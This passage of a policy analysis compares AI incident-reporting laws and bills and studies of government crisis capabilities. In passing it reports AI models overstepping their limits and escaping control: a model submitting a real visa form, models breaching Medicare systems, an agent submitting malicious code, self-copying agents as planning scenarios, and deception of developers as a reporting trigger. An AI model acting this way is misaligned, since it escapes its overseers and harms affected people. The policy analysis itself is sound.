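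Anthropic's visa applications probably fit the definition. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it. The guidance also asks companies to keep logs that nobody can alter, find the root cause of an incident and write a report afterwards. If companies follow it, governments should learn of incidents sooner and have better records to review.

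Most of the other arrangements proposed since April also concern the first of the six response steps, in which the government is told about an AI advance. Fewer would help a government decide who is in charge or give it legal power to act.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
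| California's SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage, but also some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
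| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control, theft of weights and near misses | 7 days, or sooner if the risk is imminent | Commerce Department | $2 million for each day of a violation |

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must send these reports to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, those rules will now apply from December 2027 for many uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So Article 73 seems to cover almost nothing yet. The EU did not postpone the reporting duty for general-purpose models, which matters more for systems like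 Mythos.

The same amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office receives incident reports about them. This should make it quicker to decide who is in charge, because national authorities will not first have to agree on which of them handles a chatbot.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), on 25 June. It differs from the laws mainly in requiring developers to report a dangerous capability before anyone has used it. The bill lists skills that could materially help someone attack important software or make a biological weapon, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without prompting. Mythos would almost certainly have qualified. Anthropic briefed officials about it anyway,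 but the bill would have required the company to state when it discovered the dangerous capability. That date is missing from nearly every case so far.

Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to Commerce by 19 August, 22 days before it emailed Services Australia, provided Commerce had designated the model as one the bill covers. Developers would have seven days to report from when they know, or reasonably believe, that something reportable has happened, and OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. The bill covers a model's attempts to get into systems without authorisation, whereas neither California's law nor the EU's would clearly have required a report, because nobody was hurt. The bill would not have made OpenAI notice the breach any sooner, which took weeks.

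Developers would also have to report near misses in which luck or an outsider prevented harm, such as the case in July when an open-source maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. They would not have to report bad behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, provided the model was not in production and the behaviour did not indicate what it would do in real use. This exemption is sensible because testers routinely provoke models, but the developer would be the first to judge what the behaviour indicates, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it need not report it.

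Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs about a report of imminent or continuing serious danger, and 30 days to tell them about other reports. The chairs of the House committees on homeland security and financial services are not on the list of recipients. Members of those two committees had to rely on Anthropic and the press for facts about the 2025 espionage campaign and the Treasury's Mythos meeting.

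A rival bill from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require reports within 72 hours. Three of its four triggers apply even if no harm results: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, stolen weights count only if damage follows. The FRONTIER Act has no trigger for a dangerous skill alone, so a developer could discover that a new model has skills as dangerous as Mythos's without having an incident to report. The bill's sponsor, Congressman Jay Obernolte, wants a single national standard instead of different rules in each state.

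Neither bill was close to becoming law. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and the FRONTIER Act was before the same committee in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse.

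### What officials can do with a report

Moran argues that the bill would give the government the information it needs to act quickly, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Whether a government can act quickly also depends on which agency receives the report. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Neither is an obvious place to find people who can test a frontier model. Commerce has CAISI's testers, and in June it showed that it could get a model taken offline. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access, but it has few staff.

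Mengesha and colleagues point out that each of these duties assumes the recipient can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. Their suggestion that a government with only some of these abilities may effectively have none goes too far. An emergency official in Sacramento who cannot test a model can still phone CISA, and AISI briefed Britain's cyber centre about its own agents within hours, well before anyone had finished investigating.

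Reports also become more useful as they accumulate. Hoefer argues that a collection of them can show which controls keep failing, which safeguards catch the failures and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Testers could then build evaluations from what models had actually done.

The most useful report is also the most dangerous for the company that writes it, because it records what engineers knew and when. Moran's bill would stop opponents in court from using a report against the developer, and would bar governments from using it to regulate or punish the company. But officials could still use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. If a company reported a jailbreak, officials might therefore decide that a worldwide shutdown was the best prevention, as they did in Anthropic's case in June. The bill protects developers better against lawsuits than against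 a shutdown, which is probably the outcome they fear most.

### When to warn other countries

These laws and bills tell companies when to warn a government, but not when that government should warn others. Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for this in April 2026, which officials would work through in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because it is military?
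3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a cause with recent incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Could permanent damage in one country harm others?
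8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident goes straight to international coordination if it meets the third criterion, whether or not anyone has been hurt, or if it reaches the fourth level of severity and crosses borders. Officials alert other governments to weaker signals and discard the rest.

The team tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. Grouping related cases made the biggest difference to the results. For example, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, without the subjects' consent. Any single image would have scored too low to escalate, but the episode as a whole scored high enough.

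Two of the team's decisions to discard a case are less convincing. The team discarded an alleged ricin poisoning plot that Indian authorities had disrupted, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Officials will rarely be able to confirm that in the first hours of a real case, so sending an alert would be a safer default than staying silent. The team also discarded an allegation that OpenAI had not told the authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting. AI had not caused the attack, but the company may have had a warning that the police would have wanted.

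Numerical thresholds can also be set at the wrong level. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which set several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a disruption lasting more than 24 hours and effects in two or more member states.

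Some harms never take the form of a distinct incident. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This has no start date from which to measure a response time. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and escalating when the harm rises unusually far above it. Developers would first have to count the same things, which they don't yet do.

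The criteria would mainly reduce the time before foreign governments are told. The Medicare breach would probably have met the third criterion, as a loss of control by the developer. But the framework has been tested only lightly, on ten cases scored by the people who designed it. Governments would also have to choose someone to run the framework, or Canberra's warning could still go to a public inbox.

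### Planning by capability

In an August 2026 study, Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out what a government must be able to do when a report arrives. They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the worst of them. Britain's national security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Experts disagree so widely about advanced AI that nobody can say with confidence which of its dangers belong on such a list.

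The study instead spreads its scenarios across a range of possibilities within four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind, the team chose three questions with two possible answers each. The questions for a cyber crisis are whether someone intended it, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or needs human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. Where several fitted, it preferred the more severe ones.

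Declaring the questions in advance makes it harder for planners to fill the list with the threat that most concerns them. The US government's earlier National Planning Scenarios show this danger, since 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a different team would still choose different questions.

They describe each government capability as an action and a target. "Contain" plus "computing power", for example, means cutting off the servers a model runs on. For every scenario, a rater applies three yes-or-no tests:

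- *Applicable* (*A*): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable* (*D*): could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- *Necessary* (*N*): would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores its effectiveness (*E*) from 1, negligible, to 3, major, and its side effects (*X*) from 1, low, to 3, severe.

A government can use the ratings to choose priorities in several ways. The "no-regret" rule looks for capabilities that help in many futures without doing serious damage. The score of a capability *c* is the number of scenarios *s* that pass three conditions:

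*R*(*c*) = |{*s* : *A* = 1 and *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2}|

Here is an invented example for the power to cut off computing.

| Scenario | *A* | *D* | *N* | *E* | *X* | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself onto rented servers | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| A gang attacks banks with an open model in a commercial data centre | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| An agent attacks power companies from servers that hospitals also use | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 | No |
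| A lone attacker runs a small model on a laptop | No | – | – | – | – | No |

The capability scores 2 out of 4. In the hospital case, cutting off the servers would stop the attack but could kill patients. The rule excludes this scenario altogether, whereas averaging the scores might hide the risk to patients. The deployable test doesn't affect the score, but it shows what to prepare. This government would want the power in the runaway agent case but could not arrange it in time.

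The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the team judged that all but one would generally need preparation. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so the whole response could fail if any one of those were missing. Far fewer were indispensable in the biological scenarios.

These numbers warrant a lot of caution. Four of the study's five authors did the rating, and no capability had more than two ratings, so a single generous rater could have moved any of the results. The definition of "necessary" also raises the count by including capabilities that matter only because other measures depend on them. Rating everything would take thousands of judgements. The team tried using AI models as raters, but says someone would first have to check them against experts.

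The ranking of capabilities changed little across decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top almost every time. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities with a major effect. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. If the ratings are right, coordination helps a little in most crises but rarely has a major effect.

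Mengesha and colleagues' least demanding recommendation is that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check that it has working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. This would help governments settle more quickly who is in charge, which American departments were still arguing about two months after Mythos. The events of 2026 support the recommendation well enough without the pilot's shaky numbers. Britain could include such planning in its National Capabilities Assessment, which examined 23 response capabilities in 2026, but no department is responsible for working out what AI crises would require.

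### Powers written for AI

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the largest developers to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the means to obey such an order. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, announced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped.

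The bill would shorten the time it takes to act under a legal power, though perhaps not by much, since Anthropic obeyed Commerce's June order the same evening. A power to slow a model or suspend one function might have done less damage than that export ban. The bill would also cover agents that a company runs only internally, but it would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

Moran's two bills would send capability reports to Commerce but give the shutdown power to Homeland Security. Homeland Security would have to consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That could work if one person were responsible for coordinating them. Otherwise the new law could recreate the confusion of June.

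The FRONTIER Act could shorten the assessment step. The Commerce Department would license organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry to examine how the very largest developers manage catastrophic risks. Officials would then not have to start from the company's own account.

Europe has gone further and adopted a new but narrow power. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban to tools built for this purpose and to general ones whose makers could foresee such images but lacked reasonable safeguards. The second category would plausibly include a tool like Grok, even in the separate app that Ofcom said it could not investigate. The ban took effect 322 days after X announced its wider restriction, too late for that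 emergency, but European regulators now have a specific law to use in a similar one.

### Risks that leave less time

In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that governments had it relatively easy with Mythos. They say software companies could use a private version of the model to repair flaws before attackers found them, and that a few weeks might have been enough.

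A model that helped people design biological weapons would be harder to deal with, because nobody can make a population immune to a new pathogen in a fortnight. Governments would need vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, all of which take a long time to arrange. Withholding the model for a few weeks would give them some time, but not nearly enough.

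Open models are harder to handle because nobody can undo their release. Reviewers can give some weight to a closed model's safeguards, but users can strip them out of an open one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that if officials have no agreed way to test an open model without its safeguards, security agencies will persuade politicians that a ban is the only safe choice. They want CAISI to hire more people and develop such tests now, which would make assessments faster. Similarly, they argue, a government that runs short of advanced chips in a crisis cannot call back those it has already let companies export.

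This argument, published in July, was based on the Mythos repairs going faster than they did. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The slow pace makes Mythos a less convincing example of an easy case, but it strengthens the conclusion, because even the problem with the quickest remedy was still unsolved when early access ended.

The results of Mengesha and colleagues' pilot appear to conflict with this view on biology, since its raters thought governments could improvise much more in biological crises than in cases of lost control. Both views can be right. Health agencies can start quickly because they already know how to trace an outbreak and call in laboratories, but they can't quickly produce a vaccine that does not exist. For a new pathogen, supplies probably matter more than the speed of the first meeting. Stockpiles and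 monitoring would not shorten any legal or administrative step much, but they would give officials something to use once they had decided to act.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that, after what happened in June, executives who discover that their company's next model can help make a biological weapon may keep quiet if no law requires them to report it. A duty to report would remove that choice, at least for companies that obey it. The reviews in Trump's June order would not be a substitute, because they are voluntary and their benchmark covers only hacking.

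### Stale plans, misused powers and idle stockpiles

The American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s were still shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their own list could become outdated in the same way, and they propose reviewing it whenever conditions reach signposts agreed in advance. A capability such as cutting off computing power should also stay relevant longer than a scenario about one attack. The contact list, which takes the least work to write, will become outdated fastest. CAISI changed leaders several times in two years, so a list from January would have been wrong by May.

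The objection that governments will abuse new powers is harder to answer. A homeland security secretary could use a kill switch against a company that had annoyed the president, and the two officials the secretary must consult serve the same president. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear a review process with unknown standards, in which good relations with the White House matter as much as safety. But the Trump administration stretched an old power to take Anthropic's models offline, and refusing to pass an AI statute would leave officials able to do so again. A statute could at least limit how long an order lasts and set conditions for issuing one, and a court could then check whether officials had met those conditions.

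Standing bodies also cost money in quiet years, but AISI's staff used those years to build the tests that let the institute publish results on Mythos within six days.

The cost objection has more force against biological stockpiles, because stored masks and medicines expire. Governments that buy them only for an AI-designed pathogen could easily spend a great deal preparing for one that never appears. But most of these supplies would also help in an ordinary pandemic, so health ministries can justify much of the spending without predicting what AI will do.
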